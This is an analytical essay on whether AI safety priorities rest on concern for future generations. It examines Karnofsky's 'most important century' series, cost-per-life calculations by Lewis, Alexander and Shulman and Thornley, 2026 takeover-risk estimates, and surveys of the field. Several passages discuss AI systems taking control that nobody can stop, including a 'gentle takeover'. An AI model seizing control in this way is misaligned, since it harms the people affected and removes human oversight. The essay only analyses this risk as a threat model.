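Karnofsky gives "most important century" two meanings. In the first, this century is the last chance for humans as we know them to shape the transition to a world they no longer run. In the second, events this century also determine the character of a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years. If PASTA arrives this century, he puts the probability of the first at 50% or more and of the second at 25% or more. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance of PASTA gives about one in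 three and one in six. Karnofsky therefore considered the version that critics find most alarming the less likely of the two. He also thought it more likely than not that humanity would never spread through the galaxy.

| Step in the argument | Does it need the far future? |
|---|---|
| AI could automate research this century | No |
| Automated research would transform the world within years | No |
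| AI systems with goals of their own could take control | No, since people now alive could be among the victims |
| The resulting civilisation could last for billions of years | Yes |
| Someone could fix its rulers and values permanently | Mostly, though people now alive could also suffer under a tyranny |
| Later people count equally, so what happens to them matters more | Yes |

Most of the series is about the first two steps, which are forecasts that a reader can accept or reject without any view about future generations. Karnofsky places three quarters of his probability of transformative AI this century before 2060, when someone who was 30 in 2021 will be 69, so on his numbers many of the people affected are already alive. Joe Carlsmith, who later led the team behind the technical reports, recalls a similar emphasis. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) quotes an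 early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

Karnofsky also considers what would be left of the argument if nobody could permanently lock in society's values, a part he calls "pretty hand-wavy". He concludes that the second meaning would no longer hold but the first would. He adds that he cares more about drawing attention to neglected dangers than about whether the title is literally true.

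The third step is less straightforward, because it isn't clear how badly an AI takeover would go for people alive at the time. In a 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky doubts that a takeover would necessarily kill everyone. An AI expanding through the galaxy might need very few of its resources to leave humans a pleasant life on Earth. That outcome could be tolerable for someone who counts only people now alive, but almost as bad as extinction for a total utilitarian who values human descendants, since they would lose the rest of the galaxy. The more likely this gentle takeover is, the more the case for preventing misaligned AI depends on the far future. But Karnofsky doesn't predict it with any confidence, and he still regards misalignment as the biggest single problem with AI.

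### The passages that support critics

Critics can quote the third claim in Karnofsky's summary, which ends with this century having the opportunity to shape "a future galaxy-wide civilization". The claim shows how large he thought the stakes might be, but not that he wanted such a civilisation. In the opening essay of the full series, he says it is hard to be confident whether expansion through the galaxy would be good, especially if it kept other forms of life from emerging, and that he is "not advocating excitement or glee" at the prospect. Torres describes a worldview in which our successors ought to fill the cosmos, and a critic who quotes Karnofsky as an example of it should include these reservations.

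A supplementary essay, "Why Talk About 10,000 Years From Now?", supports the critics better. Karnofsky expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so he thinks the long-run future "matters more" in some sense, at least from a perspective that counts all persons equally. He was more emphatic in the interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that if digital people are coming, they make up "most of the people we can help".

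In the same interview, he compares his blog to avant-garde jazz. A newcomer who likes Louis Armstrong may hear only noise in the music that lifelong fans prefer, and someone who wants to prevent malaria may react the same way to talk of digital people orbiting other stars. Karnofsky wanted to "bring people along" from concerns like malaria to ideas like these, which closely resembles the path from poverty to AI that Gleiberman found in the movement's recruitment model. Karnofsky, however, said publicly where he was leading readers and admitted that it sounded strange.

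Karnofsky wrote the series partly to recruit people. He asked readers to fill in a form so that his organisation and its grantees could find them when jobs came up. He also wanted AI companies and governments to employ more people who shared his concerns, one of which was getting the best outcome for the whole world "over the long future". This is clear evidence for critics who argue that longtermists shape the field by choosing whom to bring into it.

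Karnofsky's acknowledgements also support Gebru and Torres's argument that AI safety came from a small group with shared ideas. He makes few or no claims to originality and says that much of his thinking comes from Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei now runs Anthropic and is Karnofsky's brother-in-law. Karnofsky also calls the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential, and thanks Beckstead among the researchers whose analyses he used. He understands that earlier futurists and transhumanists influenced these people, but says he hasn't engaged much with those earlier writings directly. The acknowledgements show where his picture of the future came from, but not that he accepted the moral theories behind it.

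In a column republished by Common Dreams (2021), Peter Singer pointed out that Karnofsky's opening essay drew no ethical conclusions beyond asking people to take the stakes seriously. But Singer also repeated Torres's warning that thinking on this scale can make present problems seem almost insignificant. He argued that reducing poverty and paying for education are as likely as almost anything else to help if this is a pivotal time, and are worthwhile even if it isn't. That may underestimate what work on AI could achieve if Karnofsky's forecasts are right. Singer is also a little too generous about the series as a whole, because the essay about 10,000 years does contain an ethical argument.

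The series' recommendations fit poorly with the claim that longtermism drives a race to build AI. Karnofsky compares a "caution" approach, meant to avoid a catastrophe that would harm everyone, with a "competition" approach, meant to get the right country or company there first. He takes both seriously but worries that people will overrate competition, partly because it is lucrative and exciting. He suggests discouraging governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research". Four years later he joined Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful models. In the 2023 interview, after reminding listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president, he had said that a careful company at the frontier could do a lot of good and also a lot of harm.

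### Vague claims and missing rigour

Some readers complain that Karnofsky promised to examine his thesis "with as much rigor as possible" and then wrote something chatty, sensational and vague. They also object that he conflates two very different claims, that AI will transform the world this century and that nothing afterwards will matter as much. The first could be true and the second false if, say, an even more important technology arrives in 2300.

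The complaint about vagueness is partly right. Karnofsky defines his two meanings and gives odds for each, but he puts the details in an appendix, says that he doesn't "mean to be precise" and says he chose the title largely as a wake-up call. A reader who remembers only the title will remember a bolder claim than the one he defends. This looks a bit like a motte-and-bailey, except that he published the weaker claim himself as part of the same series.

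Karnofsky also considers the argument weakest on the possibility that AI could automate almost all research without causing explosive growth. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Human approvals or slow experiments could therefore limit the overall pace. He accepts that he hasn't shown in detail how AI would get past such bottlenecks.

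These faults matter more for deciding whether to believe the series than for working out Karnofsky's motives, since a funder can act on a loose argument as readily as on a tight one. But the vagueness makes it easier for critics to quote only his passages about the galaxy, and for defenders to quote only his forecasts, without misquoting him.

### "Hardcore utilitarianism"

In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky said that he had moved a long way towards what he called hardcore utilitarianism, which treats a form of utilitarianism as the whole of ethics, but was "still less than half into it". A funder who was 40% confident in a theory that put trillions of lives at stake, and who multiplied the two together, would end up giving that theory nearly all the money. Karnofsky rejects this calculation and would give the theory less than half of a large pool, in keeping with Open Philanthropy's worldview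 diversification.

Karnofsky tests the theory by imagining an asteroid about to destroy Cleveland, which someone could stop for 35 cents without changing the long-run future. A hardcore utilitarian would have to let it hit if the 35 cents could do more good elsewhere. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion lives per $100, 35 cents given to AI safety would save 3.5 billion lives in expectation. On their smallest estimate, it would save about a third of a life. Karnofsky thinks most people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians would stop the asteroid anyway, and so don't fully believe their own theory.

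He also rejects the principle that we must care equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He argues that if there is any chance the universe is infinite, a dollar given to charity might help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others, and we couldn't tell which effect was larger. To get an answer, we have to care about some people less than others. He thinks the most plausible tidy theory gives people less weight if it takes a longer computer program to pick them out from everything else in the universe. He admits that this is arbitrary and that most hardcore utilitarians hate it.

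This is hard to reconcile with the essay about 10,000 years, in which he appealed to a perspective that counts all people equally. He may have changed his mind, or in 2021 he may have been using a perspective he only partly shared. The second seems more likely because one of the two drafts Wiblin had read before the interview dated from 2017 or 2018. If so, his doubts about utilitarianism are older than the series, and he didn't invent them to answer Torres or to distance himself from FTX.

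Karnofsky said he disagreed with people who think we should worry about AI "because of this insight about the size of the future". He would start instead from the claim that we are living through an extraordinary period in history, and that "no matter what your philosophy, you should care a lot about AI". He still gave some weight to the number of people yet to come, and said that thought experiments had moved him a little towards caring whether future generations get to exist. This position is compatible with the weaker form of longtermism but not the strong one.

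Karnofsky thought effective altruists should focus mostly, though not exclusively, on AI risk, so in practice he agreed with many people whose philosophy he rejected. He and Wiblin both found this awkward.

His more recent statements are about practical work. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview he gave to 80,000 Hours after joining Anthropic, he said the field now has plenty of concrete projects and no longer needs only theorists. Wiblin quotes him as saying that people with almost any skill can help "maybe humanity's most important event ever go better". That claim is as grand as anything in the series, but someone worried only about the next twenty years could make it too. He was also speaking as an employee of a company in which his family has a large stake, which is a reason for caution unrelated to longtermism.

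### How far the quotations reach

Calling the series longtermist is fair, because Karnofsky deliberately wrote about billions of years and explained why he thought they mattered. But he took no position on whether settling the galaxy would be good, and he expected much of his argument to hold even without a permanent civilisation.

Whether Karnofsky counts as a longtermist depends on which kind of longtermism the critic means. In 2021 he believed that improving the long-term future was an important goal, and he chose to run a portfolio devoted to it. But he has also said that total utilitarianism "can't work at all", so it would misrepresent him to quote him as believing that the number of future people settles every question.

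The series and the 2021 interview are stronger evidence about Open Philanthropy than anything critics have found in Bostrom or Beckstead, because Karnofsky was in charge of the grants and named the hypothesis behind them. His description of it to 80,000 Hours included the "enormous future civilization". But he also said the team thought there was "a really good chance" that the hypothesis was true, and he wasn't sure the same decisions would follow if the chance were only 0.1%, which is still far larger than Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

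The series shows what Karnofsky, one of the AI safety field's most powerful recruiters, hoped newcomers would believe, but not which part persuaded them. A programmer who read it in 2021 and went into AI safety might have been thinking about digital people around distant stars, or just about how a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 could affect their children.

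## Would the same priorities follow without concern for the far future?

Karnofsky thought people should care a lot about AI whatever their philosophy. If he was right, a funder's decision to put AI first is only weak evidence that it did so for the sake of future generations.

How strongly a donor's choice to put AI first suggests longtermism depends on how often longtermists would make that choice and how often people who care only about the living would. Suppose 90 out of 100 longtermist donors would put AI first. If only 5 out of 100 donors who care only about the living would do the same, someone who initially thought both kinds of donor equally likely should be about 95% confident that a donor who puts AI first is a longtermist. If 60 out of 100 would, they should be only 60% confident. Both kinds of donor must hold the same beliefs about the danger, or they might choose differently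 for reasons unrelated to the far future.

### The break-even point

A one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 10% risk amounts to 800 million. Even a risk that large doesn't determine where a donor should give, because the money might barely reduce it.

A charity that saves a life for about $5,000 saves 200,000 lives with $1 billion. To match it, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the probability that everyone dies by

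200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025,

which is 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, two fifths of what the donor needs. AI safety then costs $12,500 a life, and a donor who cares only about the living should give to the charity.

However, that reduction is 1% of a deliberately low 0.1% risk. Changing either number changes the cost per life in proportion:

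| Risk that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% | $1 billion removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |

AI safety beats the charity in only three of the nine cases. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can still have good reason to give to the charity if they doubt that money reduces the risk much.

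The date matters too, because a catastrophe late in the century would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that their number falls steadily to zero over 80 years. They would lose an average of 40 years each if a catastrophe happened tomorrow, about 31 if it happened in ten years, 16 if it happened in 30, and two and a half if it happened in 60. Malaria nets mostly save small children, who might gain 60 years each. If the danger is immediate, a donor who counts years of life should therefore require about 1.5 times as much from AI safety as a donor who counts lives, and nearly four times as much if it is 30 years away.

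### A thousandfold disagreement

Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) was an early attempt at this calculation. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly, and a project that would remove 1% of that risk for $1 billion a year. If extinction would cut 32.5 years from the lives of each of 7.6 billion people, the project would save about 250,000 years of life per $1 billion, at a cost of $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis let his inputs vary, the average cost was $9,200.

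Lewis called this a good buy. It compared well with extra health care spending in rich countries, but badly with the best global health charities. He said he would have been suspicious if reducing extinction risk had come out best on a view that gives no weight to creating future people.

A commenter under his post had reached a far more favourable figure the year before. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk, saving a life costs $125. The commenter said they were probably less optimistic than that, but still preferred AI to poverty reduction "for the purposes of helping the present generation".

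The two calculations differ by a factor of a thousand in how much $1 billion reduces the risk. A factor of ten comes from the size of the risk, and a factor of a hundred comes from Lewis's assumption that someone has to pay the $1 billion every year for a century, whereas the commenter's donor pays once. The break-even point lies between the two results, so people who agree completely about future generations could easily disagree about AI.

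Lewis also noted that it matters whether a donor counts only people alive today or whoever is alive when a disaster happens. A bomb with a thousand-year timer harms nobody alive today, but most people would still object to planting it. A donor who takes the second view has a reason to prevent distant catastrophes, even without thinking it a loss if later generations never exist.

### Alexander and the suspicious coincidence

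In *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, Scott Alexander argued that longtermism rarely changes what anyone should do. He accepted that it could in principle. For example, someone might have to choose between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for someone who ignores later generations, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

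Alexander doubted that such choices come up. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for about $30 million, and thought $30 million could "probably do much better" than one in a million. His threshold is equivalent to 0.0033 percentage points per $1 billion, close to the break-even point above. His conclusion therefore depends on how much $30 million would reduce the risk, which he did not estimate.

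A reply from later in 2022, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated that saving a life costs $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through global health charities, counting only people now alive. Animal welfare work came close to AI safety, at the equivalent of $450 per human life. AI safety looks 12 times as cost-effective as global health on these estimates, but the reply's author treated the two as roughly level because figures this speculative could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The author was also suspicious of the conclusion that people should work on the same problem whether future generations count fully or not at all.

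Another commenter, who had written about this for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the first $1 billion does the most good. After tens of billions have been spent, returns might be 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise the cost of saving a life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and most of that range is worse than what global health spending achieves. Donors alone may give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026, so the cheapest opportunities may already be gone.

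Alexander answered that ordinary people wouldn't consult a cost-effectiveness table if asked to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He added that his own longtermism, "such as it is", rests on the thought that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. His essay recommends a case based on people alive today and doesn't mention this further reason. Critics could fairly cite the omission, since he is an influential writer, but the reason falls well short of strong longtermism.

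MacAskill also replied to Alexander. He didn't think the two outlooks agree about what is best to do, and said any agreement would be "a very fragile state of affairs". People recruited through fear of dying might decide that aligned AI could give them blissful digital immortality, judge the risk small by comparison, and try to speed AI up. He still believed a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

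### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It compares the cost of a policy with what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death, so a policy doesn't have to do more good per dollar than the best charity to pass.

They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

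Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

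The calculation is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the costs it includes, about 3%, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Still, spending $10 billion on AI would pass a cost-benefit test by itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 50,000, counting only Americans now alive. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious numbers, $10 billion would lower the risk by one in 10,000, though over a century.

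Worldwide, the same programme's reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives, at $80,000 each. A charitable donor who cares equally about everyone now alive would do better to fund malaria nets, but a senator who cares only about living Americans has good reason to fund the programme. An advocate's support for more government spending on AI safety is therefore much weaker evidence of longtermism than a philanthropist's choice of AI over nets.

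Critics will notice that Shulman and Thornley wrote this argument partly for longtermists and advise them to campaign for the policy it supports, because that policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That advice seems to invite the motte-and-bailey tactic. But Shulman and Thornley reject the idea that longtermists should make the modest case in public while privately lobbying for more, partly because longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

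### Where the numbers come from

The critics' best reply to these calculations is that the high estimates of risk come from the community whose motives are in question. Shulman and Thornley's working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a member of the Global Priorities Institute. Ord helped develop longtermism, and Carlsmith, whose estimate of more than 10% by 2070 they also cite, worked at Open Philanthropy. People who think extinction is the worst thing that could happen have a strong reason to look for ways it might happen, and may overestimate the risks they find.

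Some evidence about the risk comes from outside effective altruism. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. If the risk is 5%, spending $1 billion on AI safety would match a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 if it removed one two-thousandth of the risk. How much of the risk the money would remove is harder to check than the risk itself, and most estimates of it come from effective altruists.

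This objection matters more for whether the priorities are right than for what motivates people. A person who wrongly believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill their children has a reason to work on AI safety that doesn't depend on concern for the far future.

### Where the two motives part

The critics are also right that concern for the living wouldn't justify everything a longtermist might want. Eliminating a 10% risk would save 800 million people in expectation, which at $5,000 a life is worth at most $4 trillion. If 10^14 people are still to come, it would be worth $50 quadrillion under strong longtermism, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley list measures that only a longtermist would pay for, such as underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, or large salaries for researchers to stay away from technologies that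 pose even very small risks. Most governments would have to cut pensions and medical care to fund all this.

Without concern for the far future, nuclear war would rank much closer to AI. Crary describes longtermists as ranking AI and engineered pathogens as the most probable existential risks, and as seeking to protect a future lasting millions or trillions of years. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But a full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than one that ends humanity's prospects, and could kill five billion people. Assuming an AI catastrophe kills everyone, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is only about three times as high for AI as for nuclear war. Someone who cares only about the living could still put AI first, but would struggle to justify a budget that almost ignored nuclear weapons.

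Concern for people now alive and concern for the far future also support different conclusions about long delays to AI, because people now alive could die waiting for the medical benefits that Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs. Bostrom has said, however, that the paper's perspective is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

### When the danger is a few years away

The most alarming estimates of 2026 put the danger within the lifetimes of almost everyone now alive. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told the audience that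 an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge and nobody can stop them, which wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Ordinary causes kill about 0.8% of people a year, so a 10% chance of a takeover in a given year would double the average person's risk of dying that year even if the takeover killed only one person in twelve.

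In September, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a longer horizon of ten years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered current risks low but saw a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within that period without proper safeguards. Other reports, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, give the figure as "more than 10%".

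Karnofsky and Christiano both belong to the professional community that critics distrust, and Karnofsky named Christiano as one of the main sources of his ideas. Their estimates may be far too high, but anyone who believes them hardly needs to appeal to future generations to justify putting AI first. The estimates also make some delay easy to defend. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which might take six to twelve months. On Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

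A donor who accepted Lewis's numbers in 2018 and still chose AI safety over malaria nets was probably thinking of later generations. But if $1 billion spent on AI safety removed at least 1/2,000 of the risk, a donor who accepts Hubinger's number in 2026 would make the same choice for the sake of people alive today.

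## How far the sources represent people who work on and campaign for AI safety

Someone who believes the most alarming estimates of 2026 could prioritize AI for the sake of people alive today, but we can't infer from this how many people in the field do so for that reason. Surveys, studies of published research and the campaigners' own texts give a partial answer, and it differs between founders, funders, researchers, campaigners and politicians.

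None of the surveys below asked people in AI safety whom they are trying to protect. A survey could easily ask whether they would still work on AI safety if they knew that an unrelated and unavoidable disaster would end humanity in 2200. Someone worried about their children would say yes, while a strict longtermist would lose most of their reason to continue.

### Founders and today's leaders

The critics' quotations best represent the field's founders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and attributes much of its later development to effective altruists, who treat preventing existential catastrophe as a long-term moral priority. The founders are so few that reading their writing is a better method than surveying them.

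The closest thing to a survey of today's leaders is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), which reports answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them at a summit on existential risk that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median estimate of when AI will have an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs was 2033. People with those beliefs have good reason to fear for themselves and their families.

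Their spending priorities suggest a longer-term focus. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they leaned towards giving more resources to "better futures" work (+0.51), MacAskill's term for improving the futures in which humanity survives. They leaned slightly against giving more to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14). They most favoured giving more to preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). A dictatorship would also hurt people alive today, but most of the case for better futures work depends on later generations.

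A few written comments come close to the worldview Torres describes. One respondent would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another made an exception for a future in which people deliberately hand power to "a successor species that retains many of our values". A third couldn't see how humans would keep control of something far more capable than themselves. The organisers published a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common each view was.

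The survey's results also depend on who was invited to the event. One commenter estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named groups with different outlooks, including PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. The organiser who replied accepted that the event selected for people worried about existential risk. The survey therefore describes an influential group that does seem to care about the far future, but that group isn't a representative sample of the field.

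### Effective altruists

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists. About 3,000 people answered the 2022 survey, which Elsey and Moss describe in *EA Survey*. The survey included a statement close to strong longtermism, that what matters most in doing good is how we affect the very long-term future. Of those who answered, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in the middle.

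Two other statements concern assumptions behind Bostrom's largest numbers. Only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 43% disagreed. Acting on a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point also requires being roughly neutral about risk, which only 37% endorsed and 41% rejected. So most effective altruists don't endorse the calculation about simulated minds that critics quote from Bostrom, even though nearly half put the far future first.

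*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that about 1,850 people answered the survey's cause questions. Average agreement with the longtermist statement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. About 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many effective altruists who prioritise AI are also strong longtermists. If 46% of respondents still agreed with the statement in 2024, at least 24% gave AI a high priority without agreeing, which is about a third of the 70% who prioritised AI. If the two opinions were unrelated, 46% of the people who prioritise AI would agree with the statement. Pedersen and Moss found that the opinions tend to go together, so the share is probably between 46% and 66%.

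That is good evidence for the critics' claims about effective altruists. Strong longtermism is common among those who put AI first, though at least a large minority of them don't endorse it. But the evidence only shows what they believe and doesn't establish their motives.

A reader asked Pedersen and Moss why AI counts as a longtermist cause when many people expect the danger within ten years. They replied that people who rated AI highly also gave nearly twice the share of resources to longtermist causes. But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who expected AI to kill everyone in 2030 and cared nothing for later generations would have put AI there too. Pedersen and Moss also cited a link between rating AI highly and agreeing with the longtermist statement, which is much better evidence.

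In the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged effective altruists gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones, compared with 26% and 31% of the less engaged. Elsey and Moss counted AI as a longtermist cause, so these results show that committed members care more about AI and similar risks, but not why they do.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists in 2024 and found less support for longtermist priorities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus. But the survey left out anyone doing technical alignment research, who would presumably have been among the most likely to agree. AE Studio also told a reader that it wanted only people who spend more than five hours a week on a particular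 cause, a much narrower group than Rethink Priorities surveys. The question was also different, since someone can think the far future matters most and still want the movement to have several priorities.

AE Studio asked respondents to guess what other effective altruists thought, and they expected more than 40% to favour a longtermist focus. If members can be that wrong about their own movement, we should give less weight to Balwit's impression that certain views are fringe and to Torres's impression that many insiders privately find longtermism atrocious.

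AE Studio also noticed that the movement's funding matched members' guesses about each other's views more closely than their actual views. It suspected that members were judging the movement by large funders such as Open Philanthropy, which gave existential risk a higher priority than members did. This is a serious problem for anyone who answers the critics by citing members' average views, because the funders decide which projects get money.

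Respondents may also misreport their views. Rethink Priorities first asked about the longtermist statement in November and December 2022, just as FTX was collapsing and longtermism was becoming embarrassing. Some people may have played down their support, and there is no earlier figure to compare. People also don't always know their own motives, so someone who read Bostrom at 20 and had a child at 30 may sincerely give a different reason each time they are asked.

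### Safety researchers

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, but did not ask them about future generations. Their answers might have settled the question of motive. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 respondents, 18% of whom led or helped to lead an organisation. Nearly all came through LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, so people who had learned about AI risk elsewhere were probably underrepresented.

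The researchers answered standard questions about personality and three moral values: tradition, compassion and liberty. They put little weight on tradition and a lot on compassion, though less than the effective altruists did. These questions can't separate compassion for people alive now from compassion for people in the far future.

Most were under 30, and most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years. They could still have feared for their own lives, though a critic might take their timelines as a sign that they weren't worried about anything imminent. A 28-year-old who expected it in 2040 would have been 44 by then, with about half a lifetime left.

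Other studies of experts mostly collect forecasts. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 specialists answered a standard list of questions that began with whether anyone will build human-level AI and what it will look like. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety worried least about catastrophe. This may be because the arguments are persuasive, or because people who are already worried read more of them. In either case, the worried experts could be thinking about the next 50 years or the next billion.

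### What studies of the field find depends on where they look

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the critics their best academic support on this point. It argues that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this community develops: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

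They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads papers from the same forums about making those models safer. The example shows how longtermist ideas can influence the career of someone who never decides to become a longtermist, and how a fairly small community can have influence in companies, universities and government.

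*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes these researchers as saying that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". This phrase, like the similar one in *Whose Safety?*, could mean either a distant disaster or an imminent one.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and reviewed 383 papers in full. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its training data contains mislabelled pictures. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI agents and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft and nuclear power stations safe.

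Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing words beginning with "safe", "align" or "robust", but many engineers who study robustness would not describe themselves as part of AI safety. Their search also stopped in November 2023 and excluded LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place. They started with the places where engineers publish, whereas Ahmed and colleagues started with the places effective altruists built. Each study is good evidence about its own part of the field, but neither measures how large that part is.

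Their next paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), partly fixes this by expanding the collection to 1,780 safety papers, adding work from 35 organisations. These included Bostrom's old institute and the Global Priorities Institute, but also Meta, RAND and the British government's AI Security Institute. Terms connected with catastrophic risk, software bugs, backdoors and methods for looking inside models distinguished the safety papers from 1,770 papers on AI ethics, which stood out for terms connected with injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition. The two sets have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar.

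Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the idea that AI safety practitioners are "uniformly committed to strong longtermism" an oversimplified narrative. They are surely right, but Gebru and Torres don't claim uniformity. It is harder to establish what share of practitioners are longtermists, and paper topics can't show whether it is a third or nine tenths. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose not to study the two communities' philosophies, explaining that this would need anthropological or sociological research.

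### What AI researchers in general fear

Defenders often cite surveys of AI researchers to show that people with no connection to effective altruism also worry about extinction. The best known is the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group focused on the future of AI, which 2,778 researchers answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats its main result. When asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 of the researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, though people who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

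Critics prefer a survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?* analyses answers from 4,260 researchers, contacted in the summer of 2024, to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment together account for at most 12% of answers, and the share may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

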